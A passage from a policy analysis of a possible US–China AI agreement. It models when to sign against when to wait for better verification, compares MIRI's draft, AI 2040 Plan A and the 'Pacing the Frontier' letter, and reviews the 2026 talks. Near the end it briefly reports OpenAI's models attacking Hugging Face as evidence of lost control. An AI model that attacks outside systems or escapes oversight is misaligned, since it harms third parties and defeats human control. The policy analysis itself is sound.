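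This hedge gives no protection until the sensors are certified, and a power that has pulled ahead can block certification because it can nearly always find a fault in a sensor. The parties could make that harder by agreeing on a pass mark beforehand, such as detecting 95 percent of staged violations with no more than a set number of false alarms, but they would still need to trust whoever ran the test. The 1974 treaty was a softer version of this hedge. Both powers said in 1976 that they would respect its 150-kiloton limit while they waited to ratify it, so it restrained them somewhat before anyone could check compliance properly.

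### Paying for tools and buying time

Money for verification is useful whether or not the parties sign early. Suppose it raises p, the chance in the two-date model that better tools arrive, from 60 to 80 percent. An early agreement that survives is then worth:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58

After allowing for the risk of collapse, the value of signing rises from 36.8 to 0.8 × 58 − 4 = 42.4, and the value of waiting rises from 50(1 − h) to 60(1 − h). The break-even probability moves only from 26 to 29 percent. Because both options improve, two governments that disagree about when to sign can still agree to pay for the tools.

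Those who sign gain 5.6 from the money, while those who wait gain 10(1 − h), where h is the chance that the window closes. Waiting yields more unless h is above 44 percent, so the governments with the strongest reason to pay are usually those that want to wait.

The cost of verification hardware looks small beside what companies spend on AI. In his interview, Kokotajlo estimated that the first round would cost less than $10 billion and that the hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. He wants engineers to build kits that would restrict existing chips to running finished models. Scher and colleagues also want governments to start tracking chips, pay for trial inspections that use satellite data, and set up hotlines between Washington and Beijing.

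None of this stops the window from closing. Slowing development might, but a company or country that slows down alone may lose its place. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among companies, whose leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary but can't risk going first.

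Kokotajlo is more hopeful about one country going first. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would also slow. This is plausible if China learns mostly from the United States, but the effect would fade as the gap closed. American officials have already shown that they can hold back releases. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But slowing research inside the companies would take much more than restricting releases.

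A successful slowdown can make waiting better than signing. If the window has a 30 percent chance of closing, waiting is worth 35 in the model's base case, slightly less than signing. If a slowdown cuts that chance to 20 percent, waiting is worth 40, more than signing.

### Three proposals

Three proposals published between November 2025 and July 2026 combine these hedges differently.

| Proposal | What governments would agree to first | When limits would bind | Verification |
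|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Strict limits on training, chips and research | As soon as states have the political will | Inspectors at first, better devices later |
| AI 2040: Plan A, July 2026 | Joint control of chips and a shared ceiling on AI capability | From 2029 | New devices, built under the agreement |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | An international effort to develop tools | No date | The purpose of the effort |

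**MIRI's draft.** MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues one example of what MIRI wants. The draft has no end date, and its members would review it every three years. A technical body could adjust definitions quickly, subject to a veto by the Executive Council, while larger changes would need the Council's consensus. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. That condition is much stricter than ordinary exit clauses, and a great power might refuse to sign because of it.

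On the staged route to these limits, the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and shared research on verification. They would then notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential information about their data centres. Binding limits would come only after they had tested ways to check how chips are used. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and they worry about delay because each year gives governments more time to build secret facilities.

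The draft allows for a halt lasting decades, which some people who also favour a slowdown think would fail. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the START treaties lasted a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years. If a halt is likely to end anyway, the parties lose a great deal by not using the time to build AI that could help with safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AI may be neither trustworthy nor capable enough to solve the problem, and that more capable AI would be more dangerous to build. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt anyone could count on it being long enough. World leaders could always shorten a halt designed to be long.

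This disagreement depends on how long a deal would last and how much useful work people can safely get out of AI nearly as capable as humans. Neither side has strong evidence on the second point. The AI Futures Project calls a longer halt a serious proposal that might be better than its own.

**Plan A**, by the AI Futures Project, describes year by year what governments should do and is not meant as a prediction. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, find about 98.5 percent of existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries can audit. AI companies must publish how they train their models. The two countries then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability, pause in 2035 at roughly the level of the best human experts, and start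 building superintelligence in 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

Plan A combines an early agreement on control of chips with a later decision on superintelligence. Alexander reports the project's estimate that a secret programme using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate is a major reason for the schedule, because a much longer pause would give a secret programme time to succeed.

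Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, so by his forecast, a deal signed in 2029 would have about an even chance of coming after that. This is part of why his more recent advice to regulate at home first makes sense.

Friedman makes the most thorough political objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that kept a large American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Better inspections can't make up for terms that one side finds unacceptable. Friedman also notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not begun or is not on track.

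Supporters have a partial answer. Alexander argues that China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, while the United States would fear losing control of its own AI. Kokotajlo adds that superintelligence could let a president or a company end American democracy, so many Americans have a reason to want limits apart from China. But the Americans who expect to hold that power would have a reason to oppose limits, and they may have more influence over the decision. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that his team was aiming for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped others would make it more compelling.

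The authors don't claim that success is likely. In an interview, Kokotajlo gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Friedman cites their estimate that the agreement would have about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. With that figure for f in the two-date model, signing is worth 0.52 × 51 − 0.48 × 20 = 16.9. Waiting is worth 44.4(1 − h) instead of 50(1 − h), because the weak agreement that waiting parties might fall back on is riskier too. The break-even probability h is then about 62 percent. This calculation undervalues Plan A because the model assigns no value to the years before a collapse, which the plan is designed to use for as much safety research as possible.

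Other critics think Plan A controls too little or too much. A commenter on the project's announcement feared that researchers would discover a far more efficient way to train AI, which would then run on ordinary hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the sharing of such discoveries. The project team replied that the plan already slows research on algorithms and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy could also weaken the agreement, because if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing. Séb Krier complained that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls this the opposite of the truth.

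The open letter **"Pacing the Frontier"** asks for much less. It launched in late July with 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). The letter says the world may need the option to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks Washington to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let governments control how fast automated AI research advances. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

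In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the employees' letter succeeded because it asks for preparation rather than a slowdown, so people who disagree about whether AI should slow down now could all sign it. When he wrote, 1,224 people had signed, including only about 4 percent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter but thought it understated the danger. He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. He also objected that security measures and oversight would do little against a superintelligence that could improve itself. Mowshowitz largely agreed about the danger but replied that many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop", and that security measures can be necessary even if they aren't enough.

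Tim Fist noted that the letter doesn't say what any intervention would involve or give lawmakers convincing evidence of the risk. Mowshowitz thought including either would have been a serious mistake in a letter meant to attract broad support. That may be right for a letter, but a government still has to decide what the tools are for. Equipment that shows whether a chip is training a model won't help much with an agreement about secret research on algorithms.

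### When hedges work against each other

A narrow agreement can reduce the will to make a full one, as it probably did in 1963. Whether it is still worth signing depends on how much of the full agreement's benefit it captures. Suppose a full agreement is worth 100 and has a 40 percent chance of being reached. A narrow agreement worth 10, which stays in force unless a full one replaces it, is worth signing only if that chance stays above about 33 percent. If the narrow agreement is worth 40, signing it is at least as good as waiting, even if it rules out a full one.

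The 1963 treaty was probably a good trade because ending most fallout was a large benefit. A fixed limit on giant data centres could be a poor trade because its value would fall as algorithms improved, while governments could keep citing it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

Slowing down can also delay the tools. In the earlier example, a slowdown reduced the chance of the window closing from 30 to 20 percent and raised the value of waiting to 40. If it also lowered the chance of better tools from 60 to 50 percent, waiting would be worth only 36, slightly less than the 36.8 from signing at the original pace. A slowdown that exempts work on verification avoids much of this loss.

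Plan A contains a more serious conflict, because continuing to build chips would make the agreement more useful but its collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the deal would hold back software from about 2030 while the world kept building chips. Total computing power would grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The extra chips could help with safety research, but if the deal broke down, the race would restart with up to 10,000 times as much computing power.

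Plan A addresses this by making the new data centres easy to destroy if the deal fails. In the scenario, China builds its data centres in Canada and the United States builds its in Mongolia, where the other side could threaten them. Friedman objects that this could give a government a reason to seize or destroy data centres during a false alarm, before the other side acted. A contributor to the project prefers to restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow improvements in algorithms. He thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Restricting chips would leave much less computing power for a renewed race, but also less for safety research.

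Export controls raise a similar problem. Fist suggests starting with government expertise, transparency and stricter enforcement of the controls on chips. Stricter enforcement would help inspectors because fewer chips would be hidden from them. Friedman suggests that the US could ease some of the controls on China in return for cooperation. The US could do both by enforcing the controls first and then easing them in exchange for inspections, but chips sold under such a deal would be hard to recover if the inspections stopped. Mowshowitz supports Fist's suggestions but warns against doing only those things, because diplomacy also takes time.

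## Evidence that would change the decision

The hedges make a wrong choice less harmful, but two governments still have to decide whether to sign. In the two-date model's base case, they should sign if the window has more than a 26 percent chance of closing while they wait. That break-even probability, h*, is much more sensitive to some inputs than to others.

### Which inputs move the answer

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the rest at their base values. A higher h* favours waiting.

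| Input | Base | Lower value | h* | Higher value | h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: strong first agreement after waiting | 70% | 50% | 3% | 90% | 41% |
| r: upgrade of an early agreement | 50% | 20% | 47% | 80% | 6% |
| f: collapse of an early agreement | 20% | 10% | 16% | 40% | 51% |
| p: better tools arrive | 60% | 20% | 15% | 90% | 30% |
| E: value of an early agreement | 30 | 15 | 37% | 45 | 18% |
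| K: loss from a collapse | 20 | 10 | 24% | 40 | 32% |
| G: value of a strong agreement | 100 | 50 | 14% | 200 | 34% |

If upgrades are unlikely, signers will probably be stuck with their weak agreement, and the value of signing falls from 36.8 to 26.7. If collapses are frequent, with f at 40 percent, it falls to 22.6. Frequent collapses reduce the value of waiting only a little, because parties who wait fall back on a weak agreement only if the tools never come.

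Doubts about future tools favor acting early, because waiting would then mostly postpone the same weak agreement. The complaint that verification doesn't work can therefore support either side. If verification doesn't work today, f is high and waiting looks better, but if it also won't work for the next decade, p is low and there is little to wait for. Even if better tools were certain to arrive, h* would rise only to 31 percent.

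The decision depends heavily on the chance of a strong first agreement. If it is below about 48 percent, signing is better even if the window is perfectly safe. However, someone who is pessimistic about relations between Washington and Beijing will probably give lower estimates of both a and r, and the two changes largely cancel out. If both are 20 percentage points lower, h* is 21 percent, and if both are 20 points higher, it is 30 percent. It is more useful to debate whether upgrading an agreement would be harder than starting afresh.

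Disagreements about how dangerous AI is may matter less than people expect, because h* stays the same if G, E and K all double. Two people can therefore agree on when to sign even if one thinks a treaty would prevent extinction and the other thinks it would prevent some costly accidents, provided they agree on what share of the benefit a weak treaty would provide.

None of these inputs changes the decision for a government that is sure enough about the window. In every row of the table, it should sign if it puts h at 60 percent and wait if it puts h at 2 percent.

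### Signs that the window is closing

A steady gap between American and Chinese AI favors waiting the most. A sudden widening raises h, while a narrowing may make it easier to agree on terms but, in Gan's model, raises f.

Public evidence about the gap in late 2026 is poor. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that "obviously the U.S. is ahead" and President Trump saying that it leads "by a lot". Bessent also thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such a chip gap is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate of a four-to-eight-month US lead in AI, since a country can build good models with rented or imported chips, or by learning from its rival's models.

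The US government is now trying to close those routes. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November Washington issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips. Washington also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. If the restrictions work, the best Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027, and h should rise.

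h also depends on forecasts of AI progress, and experts disagree about these enough to reverse the decision. The median dates that Scher and colleagues collected for AI that automates AI research run from 2028 to 2033. Suppose such AI would close the window and waiting for better tools takes two years from the end of 2026. A median of late 2028 gives h = 50 percent, so the parties should sign in nearly every row of the table. A median of late 2033, assuming the same risk each year, gives h = 18 percent, so in the base case they should wait. If automated research had only a 50 percent chance of closing the window, even the 2028 median would give h = 25 percent, just below break-even.

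Recent industry statements lean towards the earlier dates. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that a leading AI company has said models are already helping to automate the development of their successors. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November. Neither statement gives a date, though, and a shift in independent forecasters' median dates would be better evidence.

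### Signs from verification trials

A field trial can change both p and f. If inspectors test a promising sensor in a working data centre and it fails, p might fall to 40 percent and f might rise to 30 percent, because the parties would also trust today's equipment less. The lower p favours signing and the higher f favours waiting, but f has more influence, so h* rises to 33 percent. If the trial succeeds, p might rise to 80 percent and f might fall to 10 percent, which lowers h* to 18 percent. Good news about verification therefore favours signing, even though it also makes better tools more likely.

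The most encouraging result so far comes from a laboratory, where Kimpson monitored a single chip. A trial in which American and Chinese inspectors hunted for staged violations in each other's data centres would be much stronger evidence. The two governments do not seem close to holding one, since inspections were not among the aims Bessent listed for the new AI talks before the leaders met in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* describes those aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and letting each side alert the other to serious incidents.

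### What followed the September talks

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States (Chinese announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the descriptions quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits" but mention neither limits on development nor ways to verify compliance. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called them an "AI Dialogue".

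Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions AI makes and not to let it act autonomously in major military actions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding, and TechRadar says neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This is hard to count as an early agreement in the model's sense, since the parties could disagree about what they had agreed to.

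The next AI dialogue was due by the end of November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November and said preparations were going ahead within the trade consultations. A trade dispute could therefore disrupt the AI talks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

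More contact probably raises both a and r, which changes h* only slightly. Evidence that the two governments can improve an existing agreement would matter more, because it would raise r alone. The trade truce, which began in late 2025 as a one-year arrangement and which the two sides have since extended, is a rough test. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times reports that they have also set up a Board of Trade and a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs.

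Compliance looks weaker. According to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and its rare-earth shipments remain far below their earlier level. On this evidence, the two governments can extend and add to a deal while leaving parts of it unfulfilled. An AI agreement would be harder to improve than a tariff deal, but adding joint tests of monitoring equipment to the incident channel within a year or two would be a good reason to raise r.

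Unofficial contacts could help if the official talks fail. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that has met twelve times since 2019 and produced a shared glossary of AI terms. The essay also said that no official framework for AI cooperation had followed the 2025 trade truce and that none might emerge under Trump. The September agreement made that assessment out of date, so forecasts of diplomacy should have wide margins of error too.

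### Official positions on a pause

Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, which wants the two governments to discuss slowing AI development, says Chinese cooperation might therefore change his answer, but admits that he might still refuse. His remarks after Shenzhen support the view that he would still refuse, since he said the United States "must stay ahead" and treated the understanding on military AI as unrelated to the competition.

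Trump's position leaves some room for regulation. He told a reporter after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but he didn't propose a pause. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. The broadcaster asked the United States to separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and to prove that any rules would bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met much of the second condition, because it has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open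 models.

The clearest support for slowing AI development comes from people and companies that can't sign treaties. Anthropic wants a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development "as soon as possible", and OpenAI's chief scientist has written in favour of coordinating to slow down as needed. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development without waiting for 2027.

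These statements give little reason to expect a strong agreement soon, which would lower a. They also suggest that the early agreement on offer may be much weaker than the one in the model. The decision is difficult if the agreement would restrain somebody, but if it only creates an incident channel, the two governments should probably accept it, since a channel is unlikely to do harm or make a later treaty harder to reach.

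### What it is worth to find out

Governments could also study the question before deciding. Suppose they think h is equally likely to be 10 or 60 percent. On average it is 35 percent, so waiting is worth 50 × 0.65 = 32.5, and signing is better at 36.8. If a study could tell them which figure was right, they would wait in the safer case, for 45, and sign in the other, for 36.8. The expected value with the study is:

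(45 + 36.8) / 2 = 40.9

The *value of information* is 4.1, the difference between 40.9 with the study and 36.8 without it. But if the study delays the decision, and the window closes during that delay with probability d, the plan is worth 40.9 × (1 − d), which is more than 36.8 only if d is less than 10 percent.

Real studies are less reliable. If this one were right 80 percent of the time, h would average 20 percent after a reassuring result, so the governments would wait and expect 40. The plan would be worth 38.4, and they could accept only about a 4 percent chance of losing the window. A study that was right less than about 67 percent of the time would be worthless, because the governments should sign whatever the result.

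The same method shows which other questions deserve a study. In the next table, h is 30 percent, so without more information, signing is slightly better than waiting. In each row, one other input is assumed to be equally likely to take either of two values, and a perfect study could reveal which one is correct.

| Question | Possible values | Value with the answer | Gain | Largest acceptable risk from delay |
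|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will early agreements collapse? (f) | 0% or 40% | 41.6 | 4.8 | 12% |
| Will upgrades succeed? (r) | 20% or 80% | 40.9 | 4.1 | 10% |
| Would waiting lead to a strong agreement? (a) | 50% or 90% | 40.1 | 3.3 | 8% |
| Will better tools arrive? (p) | 20% or 100% | 37.3 | 0.5 | 1% |

Knowing for certain whether the tools will arrive is worth surprisingly little. They make both options better, so the answer rarely changes which one to choose. A government with a small research budget should spend it on why agreements collapse and how rivals improve them before it pays for another forecast of when sensors will be ready. (Building the sensors is another matter.)

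Much of this research needn't delay anything, because officials can commission a study on the first day of negotiations. In that case d is close to zero, and even a small gain makes the research worthwhile.

### Acting before there is proof

People who work on AI policy call a closely related problem the *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt useless or harmful measures, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting only after the damage is done. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that nobody has yet worked out enough concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. He expects deadly mistakes to continue until a catastrophe forces a rethink, and he wants governments to work out these scenarios before that happens.

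The value of evidence depends on when it arrives as well as how good it is. Suppose governments could get certain proof of h, but there was a 30 percent chance that the window would close first. Waiting for the proof would be worth 40.9 × 0.7 = 28.6, much less than signing at once. Waiting for the study that is right only 80 percent of the time, with a 2 percent risk from delay, is worth 37.6. So weaker evidence that arrives soon can justify a short delay even when waiting longer for proof would not be worthwhile.

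Accidents short of catastrophe also provide early evidence. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this by far the most visceral evidence yet of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the attack and answer their questions. Such a briefing might persuade a sceptical government that it has something to gain from an agreement, though it wouldn't show how long the window will stay open.

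### When nobody can defend a probability

If two governments can't defend any figure for h, they can still compare their choices by *regret*, which is how much less a choice yields in a given scenario than the better choice would have. Under the *minimax regret* rule, they pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

| Scenario | Signing | Waiting | Regret from signing | Regret from waiting |
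|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe window (h = 10%) | 36.8 | 45 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Closing window (h = 60%) | 36.8 | 20 | 0 | 16.8 |
| Safe window, fragile agreement (h = 10%, f = 40%) | 22.6 | 41.4 | 18.8 | 0 |

With only the first two scenarios, the rule favours signing, because its worst regret is 8.2, compared with 16.8 for waiting. Adding the fragile agreement raises the worst regret from signing to 18.8, so the rule then favours waiting. Whoever writes the list of scenarios can therefore decide the result. The rule also gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one, which ignores whatever the governments know about how likely each scenario is.

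A stranger objection to the rule is that adding an option it rules out can change the choice between the others. In the first two scenarios, an adviser might propose holding out for a perfect treaty, worth 55 if the window is safe and nothing if it is closing. The largest regret from signing would then rise from 8.2 to 18.2, because signers would miss out on 55 if the window is safe. The largest regret from waiting would stay at 16.8, and the largest regret from holding out would be 36.8. A government following the rule would therefore reject the adviser's proposal but switch from signing to waiting. It shouldn't change its decision just because someone mentioned an option it rejects.

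Regrets are more useful for finding out how much precision the decision needs. In the first two scenarios, signing is better if the chance that the window is closing, and not safe, is above:

8.2 / (8.2 + 16.8) = 33%

Officials who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is more than a third, which is enough to settle this example. If they can't agree on that either, they have found the disagreement that a study should address.

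### Who supplies the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. A government gains from delay if it expects to extend its lead or to catch up, and it can justify delay by saying that verification isn't ready or that its rival would never agree. Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, is also the source of the claim that China won't pause, which those talks could test. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks Beijing's aim at this year's summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". His view may reflect Taiwan's own interests, but frequent meetings can serve to delay an agreement as well as to reach one.

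Supporters of early action have biases too. A group that has campaigned for a treaty for years will tend to notice signs that time is short. Companies that build AI report on their own models' abilities, and may exaggerate them to impress investors or play them down to avoid regulation. Engineers who develop monitoring devices want governments to believe the devices will work.

A statement is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it whether or not it was true. Suppose a government that wants delay would call inspection tools unready 90 percent of the time if they were unready, and 80 percent of the time if they were ready. An observer who starts with even odds should become only 53 percent confident that the tools are unready. If the same government admitted that the tools were ready, the observer should become 67 percent confident that it was right, because a government that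 wants delay has little reason to say so.

Actions that require a government to give something up are usually more informative than statements. Funding field trials, letting a rival's engineers examine a sensor, and publishing in advance the result that would justify signing are harder to fake than a speech. If a government says it is waiting for better tools but won't name the test they have to pass or help pay for it, its rival has good reason to suspect that it just wants more time.
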